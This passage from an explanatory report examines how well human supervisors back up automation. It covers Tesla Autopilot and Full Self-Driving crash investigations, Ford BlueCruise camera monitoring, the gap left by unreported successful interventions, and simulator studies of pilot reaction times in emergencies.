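State rules in 2019 differed widely on what a company had to show about its operators. California required a permit, special training, and an operator who was either driving or actively monitoring the car. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but every company testing there had applied for one. The state asked applicants how they would deal with fatigue and inattention, and for tests above 25 mph it asked for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. All the companies used two operators. Twenty months after Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer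 to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators and have experts review it before testing began. At that time, another company could still legally test in Arizona just as Uber had.

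## Tesla Autopilot: the assumption that drivers stay engaged

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have a supervising job similar to that of Uber's safety drivers, but they are ordinary customers rather than trained employees with a rulebook. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road, notice what the software misses and take over at once. SAE International, which writes engineering standards, classifies this as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation from 0 to 5.

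Tesla's assumption that drivers would stay engaged appeared in its owner's manual. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) quotes the 2016 edition, which said Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Vehicles can enter or leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so no traffic crosses it.

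Tesla could sell the cars without any regulator accepting that assumption. US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and decide when a new technology is ready. NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured, as it did for electronic stability control. That technology reached the market in the 1990s and became mandatory in 2011. NHTSA had no standard for keeping drivers attentive when they used Level 2 automation.

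NHTSA often starts investigating a car's safety when the car is already on the road. In September 2026, it opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit began on the day the first Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin.

### Hands as a stand-in for attention

Autopilot monitored drivers by measuring torque (twisting force) on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. If the car measured no torque for long enough, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime with a last message. If the driver still did nothing, the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

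With the software of early 2016, drivers traveling above 45 mph could take their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first message appeared. At lower speeds, it appeared only on certain curves. A car at 74 mph covers about 6 miles (10 km) in five minutes. A United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in early 2018, called for a warning after 15 seconds and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

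Torque is also a poor measure of attention, because driving depends mostly on sight and a hand on the wheel gives little information about where the driver is looking. The check passes a driver who is watching a film with one hand on the wheel and fails one who is watching the road with both hands in their lap. Drivers can learn to touch the wheel when the message appears and then go back to what they were doing.

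### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S traveling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot had not identified the truck, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The car's automatic emergency braking was not designed to respond to crossing traffic. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed theirs to do so in cars up to the 2016 model year.

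Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. It displayed the message to hold the wheel seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never reached the louder chime. By the system's test, the driver was responding properly, although he once went nearly six minutes between alerts without touching the wheel. His last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

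The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The truck was a danger for only part of that time, because a witness saw the Tesla come over a rise before the truck began to turn. The board still concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

The manual's advice about roads had not worked either. Autopilot was available on both highways on the driver's route, although both had ordinary junctions and one had no central divider. The software classed the highway where he crashed as a "preferred" road and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph there. Christopher Hart, a member of the board, wrote separately that very few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" may make them think they don't need to pay attention.

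The board determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged.

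In September 2016 Tesla shortened the delay before the first warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph. After three warnings, Autosteer also switched off for an hour, or until the driver restarted the car. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

### Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X left out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The cushion that should have absorbed the impact was still damaged from an earlier crash. The NTSB found that the driver did not respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game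 on his phone. It also said that the car's ineffective monitoring had made it easier for him to be inattentive.

The car's data show that steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of whether a driver is engaged. The car detected the driver's hands for 34 seconds of the last minute before the crash, though not in the final six seconds, so a check on his hands would have rated him engaged for more than half of that minute. He had received two visual warnings and one chime during the same stretch of driving, all more than 15 minutes before the crash.

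In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, Ulahannan, Florek and colleagues question whether "driver distraction" is the right classification for this crash. The objection has some merit, because automation complacency may have caused the phone use.

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck pulled across a highway, and a Model 3 drove under its trailer at about 68 mph, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot only about 10 seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for almost the last eight seconds, which was too short a time to trigger a reminder. The vigilance decrement can hardly explain a lapse so soon, so a habit from earlier drives is more likely. The NTSB again found that Tesla had not limited Autopilot to suitable roads. It also faulted NHTSA for not developing a way to check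 that carmakers set such limits.

Tesla had not answered the board's 2017 recommendations by September 2019, Fortune (2019) reported. The other five manufacturers had replied, according to The Drive. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly defended the company's decision not to monitor drivers with eye tracking, calling the technology "ineffective".

### NHTSA's change of position

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can order a recall. It investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017, having identified no defect and no incident in which the system had failed to perform as designed. The agency reasoned that Autopilot required the driver's "continual and full attention". It thus used the assumption that drivers would stay attentive as a reason for finding no fault, without establishing how often they did. It also wrote that closing the case was not a finding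 that no defect existed.

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021 because Teslas kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. In one early case, in January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a stopped fire truck in Culver City, California. According to Consumer Reports, the car detected the truck 0.49 seconds before impact, and the driver said he had not seen it until after the crash. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in June 2022. By then it covered 830,000 cars and 16 such crashes, which had injured 15 people and killed one, according to Fortune (2022).

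In crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, on average. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Upgrades Tesla Investigation Into Emergency Vehicle Crashes* (2022), which quotes these findings, calls the drivers' failure to react "baffling". The failure is less baffling given what is known about complacency. Takeover experiments usually time drivers from the moment the car asks for help, but these drivers had to notice the danger for themselves.

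### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). Staff studied video, data logs and other records in depth for 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. They found the other 510 through a standing order that requires carmakers to report crashes involving Level 2 systems. For those, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some.

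| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
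| Excluded: other reasons | 37 | 0 |

News reports often cite 467 Autopilot crashes, a figure that is the sum of the top three rows. It leaves out about half the crashes that NHTSA examined, including 16 of the 29 fatal ones.

The frontal crashes give the most direct evidence of whether drivers were watching. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible before the crash. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, between 5 and 10 seconds in 40, between 2 and 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on drivers' reactions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied the checks that Autopilot used at the time.

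The figures are biased because NHTSA included in this group only crashes that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. They therefore cannot show how often drivers have enough time to respond. They do show that many of these drivers failed to notice the hazard, the second of the five steps in a human response, even though they had several seconds to do so.

Some drivers crashed after switching off Autosteer by accident. A firm enough pull on the wheel turned off the automatic steering but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in depth, 43 happened within five seconds of the pull. In the competing systems NHTSA tested, lane centering paused when a driver corrected the steering, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the correction and then switched Autosteer off, which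 NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on drivers with a system that did a great deal for them and was easy to switch on. The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse.

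### The recall and the query into it

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a wireless software update. According to Teslarati, the changes included extra checks on drivers who use Autosteer away from limited-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

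When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Some cars with the update had already crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised doubts, as Quartz reported. Those crashes do not prove that the update failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. Properly assessing the recall would require comparing drivers' attention, or crashes per mile under similar conditions, before and after the update.

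Tesla had never submitted its assumption about drivers to a regulator, as Boeing had with its assumption about pilots, so NHTSA had no earlier approval to reopen. It had to find a pattern of crashes and build a defect case from it. The recall came more than seven years after the Williston crash.

### Tesla's defense and the Benavides verdict

Tesla has long maintained that Autopilot makes driving safer. In 2019 it told Consumer Reports that owners had driven billions of miles with it and that company data showed they were safer than unassisted drivers. It also said the car repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and blocks Autopilot if they ignore the warnings.

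In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami heard a similar defense in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case concerned an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Model S on Autopilot dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

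Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jury assigned him 67 percent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The operator was the only person convicted after the Uber crash, whereas the Miami jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla, which had relied on him to supervise Autopilot. The verdict settles liability for one crash and does not measure how often drivers fail to supervise.

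### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Tesla's more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also steers through junctions and city streets, but it still needs a driver who watches the road and can take over at any time. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes two NHTSA investigations of the system. One, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which cars reportedly broke traffic laws, leading to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

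The other investigation began in 2024 after crashes in fog and other poor visibility. In March 2026 NHTSA moved it to the stage that can lead to a recall, which would affect 3.2 million cars. The software is supposed to recognize when its cameras cannot see well and alert the driver. NHTSA (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not recognize common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the software, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. The agency typically finishes this stage within 18 months, according to Electrek, or by around September 2027 in this case.

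Crashes have continued. A Tesla crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man, and Lambert reports that the company's data showed driver assistance was on (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). The published records in these cases are partly redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn about the software or the drivers.

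Reports that a driver-assistance system was engaged during a crash can mislead. In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. Condon reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without the car's data, investigators might have counted the crash as a software failure.

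### Ford BlueCruise: cameras on the driver

Monitoring drivers with a camera is an obvious improvement on measuring steering-wheel torque. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways while a camera tracks their face and eyes. Two Mustang Mach-Es in this mode still hit stationary cars at highway speed in early 2024, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the findings on both crashes.

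The driver in San Antonio, Texas, was probably looking at the navigation screen. Ford's system timed how long he looked away from the road, but a brief glance forward reset the timer. Suppose such a system sounds an alert after five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks down for four seconds and up for half a second would never hear it, although he would be watching the road only a ninth of the time. Uber's test driver also looked down mostly in short glances.

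In Philadelphia, the driver had drunk alcohol, was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably using her phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the driver's view of the road, so the system would have let her use the phone in that position without an alert.

Moments before each crash, the driver ahead of the Ford saw the stopped vehicle and swerved around it. One of those drivers then lost control and hit the barriers, so avoiding the vehicle was not easy. The board concluded that the two Ford drivers also had an adequate opportunity to see the hazard and take evasive action.

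Ford allowed drivers to switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and to set the speed control up to 20 mph above the speed limit. Even if left on, the emergency braking would probably not have coped with a stationary car at night at those speeds. CBT News reports that the board believes an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes either.

Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" and pointed to alcohol as a key factor, according to ArcaMax. NHTSA took a similar position on Autopilot in 2017. A system can work as designed even when the driver it depends on is not watching.

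Cameras can still be useful despite the two crashes. They detect a driver who looks away for a long time, which steering-wheel torque sensors cannot do, though nobody has counted the crashes they prevented. The board wants Ford's system to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. Euro NCAP and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already test driver monitoring more strictly than any US rule does.

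### Crashes without miles

Crash reports include the times drivers failed to prevent a crash, but almost none of the times they succeeded. If Autopilot misses 10,000 stopped vehicles and drivers hit 100 of them, the catch rate (the share of misses in which the driver prevents a crash) is 99 percent. If Autopilot misses only 200 and drivers still hit 100, the catch rate is 50 percent. An investigator with only the crash reports would see the same 100 crashes in both cases.

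Miles driven are a cruder measure of exposure, but they would allow a comparison of crash rates. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report both crashes and the miles driven with automation on. A fair comparison would also have to account for road type. Autopilot is meant for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so its crash rate should look low even if it adds nothing to safety.

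The crash counts are uncertain too. Tesla's cars automatically send the company crash data, but mostly when the airbags or similar devices have deployed, and only if the antenna survives and there is a mobile signal. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles per deployment. Comparing such a figure with a rate for all police-reported crashes would make Tesla's cars look more than five times safer than they were.

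Comparisons between brands have a similar problem, since most of Tesla's competitors learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Ford's cars, for example, did not automatically notify the company when an airbag deployed. The NTSB concluded in 2026 that the federal database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. NHTSA judged that differences in how companies learn of crashes did not fully explain Tesla's larger number of reports, and it based its defect finding on the circumstances of the crashes as well as their number.

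Ford has reported that drivers have covered one billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The three deaths in San Antonio and Philadelphia can't fairly be compared with the roughly 12 deaths per billion miles in American traffic as a whole, because they are only the deaths that the NTSB investigated in two crashes, and the general rate includes old cars and dangerous rural roads. To judge BlueCruise, an assessor would need a record of every serious crash within that billion miles, and the record of similar cars on the same highways without it.

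## What accident reports leave out: successful interventions

Crash reports omit the times a Tesla driver prevented a crash, and the evidence on pilots has the same gap. Investigators may write hundreds of pages when a crew fails to stop a malfunction from causing an accident, but usually nobody writes anything when the crew succeeds. This gap is the main objection to using accidents to judge how well people serve as a safety backstop.

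Suppose a fleet has 5,000 faults a year that would each cause an accident if the crew did not intervene, and crews prevent 99 percent of those accidents. The accident reports would describe only the 50 cases in which the crew did not prevent the accident, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that crews always fail.

In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) warn that this gap distorts decisions about automation. Analysts implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and advocates of automation use that figure to argue for a smaller human role. In the example above, the figure would be 100 percent, yet removing the crews would multiply accidents by 100. Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to a wartime study of bombers. The first plan was to add armor where returning aircraft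 had the most bullet holes, but the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back.

The objection is weaker against a specific assumption about how crews respond. If the fleet's safety assessment had assumed that crews stop 99.9 percent of faults, it would have predicted five accidents a year. Fifty accidents a year would refute that assumption, even though the crews succeeded 99 times in 100. But this test requires counting the faults as well as the accidents, and faults that crews handle successfully are easy to miss. The Lion Air flight that landed safely with the MCAS malfunction might have gone unnoticed if the same aircraft had not crashed the next morning.

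### Observers in the cockpit

One way to find successful interventions is to watch ordinary flights. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of FAA and industry experts, uses audits of 9,155 flights worldwide in which trained observers sat in the cockpit and noted problems and how the crew handled them. They recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of the flights and bad weather on almost 60 percent. Only one flight in ten went as originally planned. The group concluded that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to reduce risk, but that hardly anyone collects data on what they do right. One reason, according to the pilots and air traffic controllers in the NASA study, is that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, not as something to report.

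In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA team used the 20 percent figure to estimate how many times pilots intervene for each accident. The article appeared in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller cockpit crews. Between 2007 and 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. If pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20 percent of those flights, they intervened about 126,000 times per accident. The team's published figure is more than 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error, which matches this calculation if human error contributes to 80 percent of accidents.

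Many malfunctions would have harmed nobody even if the crew had done nothing, so that ratio does not give the share of potential accidents that pilots prevented. If one in 1,000 malfunctions would otherwise have caused an accident, pilots prevented 157 accidents for each one that happened, or about 99.4 percent. If only one in 10,000 would have, they prevented about 94 percent. The audit figures are not enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth. The calculation also compares interventions after malfunctions with human-error accidents of every kind, including those in which nothing on the aircraft had failed.

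A safe outcome does not prove that the crew responded as expected. Airlines generally tell pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstabilized, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. In the audits, crews broke off only 3 percent of such approaches. They landed safely from the other 97 percent, although about a tenth of these approaches ended in a landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. A safety assessment that assumed crews would break off the approach would have been wrong 97 percent of the time. Holbrook and colleagues criticize existing classifications of pilot behavior for confusing good outcomes with good actions in this way.

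### Crews that landed without a diagnosis

*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023) looks more closely at what crews do after a malfunction. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, of the Volpe Center, a US government transportation research center, searched a NASA database of voluntary incident reports and found 456 records from April 2021 to July 2022. They discarded the 128 shortest and read the others in random order until they had 20 in which a malfunction affected, or could have affected, the crew's control of the aircraft.

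Crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of the 20 cases. Some had conflicting readings, and others could not tell whether a fault was real or an instrument was wrong. Most crews followed the appropriate checklist, but in a few cases the checklists did not cover the problem. Almost none of the crews could fix the fault in flight, and most diverted or turned back as a precaution.

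A crew can therefore fail at diagnosis, the third of the five steps in a human response, and still land safely if the aircraft remains controllable and there is enough time. Such a landing is a success, but it does not support an assumption that the crew will identify the fault. The reports also cannot show how fast crews respond, because pilots wrote them from memory and did not say how long each step took. They cannot show how often crews succeed either, because pilots chose which events to report.

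The researchers also reviewed five accidents picked by the FAA: the two 737 MAX crashes and three flights that everyone survived. The surviving crews were more experienced than the MAX crews, and two of them were under much less time pressure. On Qantas flight 32 in 2010, an engine failure damaged many other systems. The crew spent 50 minutes working through warning messages and landed an hour and 50 minutes after the failure. The researchers call their conclusions somewhat speculative because they go beyond what the accident reports directly state. The crews may also have differed in their command of English, and some faults were harder to diagnose than others.

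Their literature review includes a 1998 industry study that does account for exposure. Engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, but accidents in which a crew mishandled an engine malfunction remained about as frequent per departure. Crews must therefore have been mishandling a growing share of malfunctions. The review suggests that one reason may be that pilots no longer started out as flight engineers, who were experts in engine trouble. Another possible reason, based on Bainbridge's argument, is that rarer failures give crews less practice.

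### Timing real recoveries

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the FAA's research and development center, has tried to measure pilots' responses in real flights. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes how the researchers searched five years of data from 30 million flights for stalls and for aircraft that came too close to each other. The search left 16,000 flight records. Onboard recorders had logged the alerts and the pilots' control movements, so the researchers could time each step of the recovery and check whether the crew had followed the procedure. They also compared the time crews took with the time available, and calculated how likely a crew was to run out of time or make a mistake.

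This approach largely avoids the selection problem because it starts with the dangerous event and includes the crews who recovered. However, McCollum does not give the measured times or error probabilities. Stalls and close encounters normally set off a specific warning that crews have practiced responding to, so the results may not apply to faults that a crew first has to diagnose.

Even 16,000 events are too few to confirm the most demanding assumptions. If all those crews had succeeded, the data would show with 95 percent confidence only that the crew failure rate is below about one in 5,300. The hazard rating for MCAS required a rate of no more than one in 10,000.

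### US Airways 1549 and Air France 447

Two emergencies in 2009 show how differently crews can perform in about the same amount of time. On 15 January, about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds about 2,800 feet (850 m) above the ground, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Less than four minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

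According to Chandra and colleagues, the pilots had neither training nor a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. The checklist they used was written for higher altitudes and was too long to finish. Sullenberger switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how this kept electricity flowing to the flight computers, which helped protect the aircraft from stalling.

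To find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway, investigators had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Informa Markets reports that they landed at LaGuardia or nearby Teterboro in 8 of 15 runs, but these pilots knew what was coming and turned toward the airport at once. CBS News quotes the NTSB's caution that an immediate turn doesn't allow for the time a crew needs to recognize the bird strike and decide what to do. When investigators added 35 seconds for this, the aircraft did not reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

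Investigators allowed 35 seconds for Sullenberger to work out what had happened and choose where to land. That is more than ten times the three-second delay in the FAA's autopilot tests, which doesn't include the time a pilot needs to recognize the fault. The 35 seconds applied to one emergency and were not an average measured across many crews, but a delay that long would have turned a survivable return to the airport into a crash.

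Good visibility, calm water and ferries that picked everyone up within 20 minutes also helped, according to the NTSB. The aircraft also carried safety equipment for long flights over water, although the rules did not require it for this trip.

On 1 June, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) recounts that the airspeed readings temporarily disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode. In that mode the computers no longer prevented a stall. The captain had left two copilots at the controls, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft went from cruising flight into the ocean within four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died.

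AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots never recovered from the stall. French investigators, quoted in Flying magazine, described the crew as "completely surprised" and said it ended in "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

The two crews had similarly little time, but the Air France crew's cues were harder to interpret. Losing both engines was unmistakable, and it left Sullenberger's crew with one urgent goal, finding a place to land. The Air France crew had conflicting readings in an aircraft that was still flying normally, and the safest response was to hold its attitude and thrust steady. Later, the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell very low, so lowering the nose, the correct action, could set it off again.

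The crews' training also differed. Neither crew had practiced its exact emergency, but Sullenberger's had trained for engine failures and for a water landing with one engine working. The Air France copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other differences may also have mattered, including the Air France captain's absence and the loss of stall protection. Two flights are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

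Before Air France 447 crashed in June 2009, other A330 and A340 crews had temporarily lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. Regulators knew about the problem with the sensors but had not made replacement mandatory. An assessor at the time could have taken those landings as evidence that crews cope with the failure, while someone who knew only about flight 447 might conclude that they do not. Estimating how often crews cope would require counting both the landings and the crash.

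### Saving a flight and meeting an assumption

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) chose to study accidents in which pilots prevented the worst outcome. For example, when United Airlines flight 232 lost all hydraulic power to its flight controls in 1989, the crew steered with engine thrust, and most of the people on board survived. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, a software fault twice pitched the aircraft down. The captain did not learn the cause during the flight, but he landed using the first officer's instruments.

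Sarter and colleagues conclude from such cases that airliners will continue to need pilots to handle hidden software faults, failures that designers did not anticipate, and floods of alarms. Because they chose flights that ended well, their sample has the opposite bias from accident files and cannot show how often crews succeed. But a few cases are enough to show that people can solve problems that nobody had written a procedure for. This is a good reason to keep pilots in the cockpit, and anyone proposing to replace them should have to show what would take over this work.

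A successful intervention does not show that a crew will take a particular action by a particular deadline. If designers had assumed that a crew losing both engines at 2,800 feet would turn back immediately and reach a runway, Sullenberger's crew would not have met that assumption, even though they saved everyone on board.

A good overall record can also hide a fault that crews cannot handle. If crews always stop 99 of 100 equally common faults and never stop the last, their overall catch rate is 99 percent. An assessor might then give them 99 percent credit for every fault, even though the correct credit for the last one is zero.

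## Simulator and laboratory measurements of human response

Averages across many faults can hide one that crews cannot handle. Researchers can test that fault directly by giving it to many people in a simulator. Because the researchers know when the fault began, they can time each response, and they count the people who cope as well as those who do not. The main drawback is that participants know they are in an experiment.

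### Pilots' reactions with and without an alert

*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, describes simulator studies of one aircraft from the early 1980s. When an alert called for immediate action, pilots took two to three seconds to detect it, five to six to decide what to do, and one or two to start doing it. The researchers concluded that a pilot should have eight to eleven seconds in total. Deciding alone took about twice as long as the three-second delay in the FAA's autopilot tests, although a runaway autopilot has a more obvious remedy than most faults. The captains of the two 737 MAX flights that crashed began to trim 11 and 12 seconds after MCAS first activated, at or just beyond the top of the recommended range.

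Pilots can respond much faster when they expect a command. In early trials of a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, they took between one and seven seconds to move the controls. A later prototype warned pilots of the other aircraft 40 seconds before the command and gave each pilot several commands during the session. The average response time fell below two seconds. Pilots took longer when the system reversed its command, for example by ordering a climb after a descent. The FAA's model of the system assumes that pilots start the maneuver within five seconds, but the slowest pilots in the early trials took longer.

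Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, measured how much an alert matters. They put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots, all qualified Airbus A320 captains, through three failures in an A320 simulator in Shanghai:

| Failure | Alert | Test pilots' average reaction | Airline pilots' average reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after takeoff | flashing display and spoken warning | 3.96 seconds | 4.05 seconds |
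| Jammed stabilizer on approach | warning message | 5.54 seconds | 4.86 seconds |
| Blocked airspeed sensors during the climb | none | 23.38 seconds | 42.63 seconds |

The two groups' reaction times did not differ significantly when there was an alert. Without one, the pilots had to notice for themselves that the airspeed reading did not fit the aircraft's behavior, and the airline pilots took almost twice as long as the test pilots. Reaction time ran from the blockage until the pilot leveled the aircraft, so it includes the time before the pilot suspected a fault. The airline pilots' average exceeded the 35 seconds that the NTSB allowed Captain Sullenberger for recognizing the bird strike and choosing a course. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the NTSB cited no data for that figure.

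Each group had only eight pilots, so the averages are rough. The test pilots also averaged about 3,400 more flight hours, so general experience may account for part of their advantage. Still, the result suggests that manufacturers should be cautious about using test pilots to check assumptions about airline crews. Test pilots may be adequate substitutes when a clear alert signals the fault, but they are poor ones when the crew has to discover it. MCAS had no alert of its own, and Boeing test pilots flew the 2016 simulator tests of a false activation, according to Aerospace America. Cardosi and colleagues say that test pilots cannot provide the best predictions of how typical pilots will behave, and that there is not yet a valid method for reliably predicting what pilots will do in service.

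### Fast responses and correct responses

A pilot can react quickly and still respond incorrectly. In the wind shear test, the airline pilots reacted as quickly as the test pilots but then flew less accurately, missing the target pitch angle by an average of 3.6 degrees, compared with 2.3 for the test pilots. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens as saying that people who respond faster generally make more errors.

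Average times can also leave out the people who failed. Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, studied 16 pilots from a French aerospace engineering school. Air traffic control told the pilots to speed up and descend, but the simulated aircraft leveled off by itself to avoid flying too fast. Only seven pilots understood why and slowed down, after an average of 18 seconds, which excludes the nine who did not. When the researchers added cues showing that the pilot's settings conflicted with the automation, every pilot responded correctly, and faster. The pilots' experience with automated functions ranged from 15 to 700 hours, so the failure rate may not apply to airline captains. But the large effect of the cues suggests the display was a major part of the problem.

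Experienced airline pilots also make mistakes when an emergency they have trained for occurs in an unfamiliar way. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched their training exercises. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that published the study, reports that all 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not practiced, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. An assessor who used a routine training check to predict how these pilots would respond to a real emergency would have been too optimistic.

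One explanation is that surprise disrupts thinking. A study for EASA, the European aviation regulator, says that startled pilots may abandon well-learned procedures for the first thing that comes to mind. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) notes that in some accidents pilots reacted wrongly or did not react in time.

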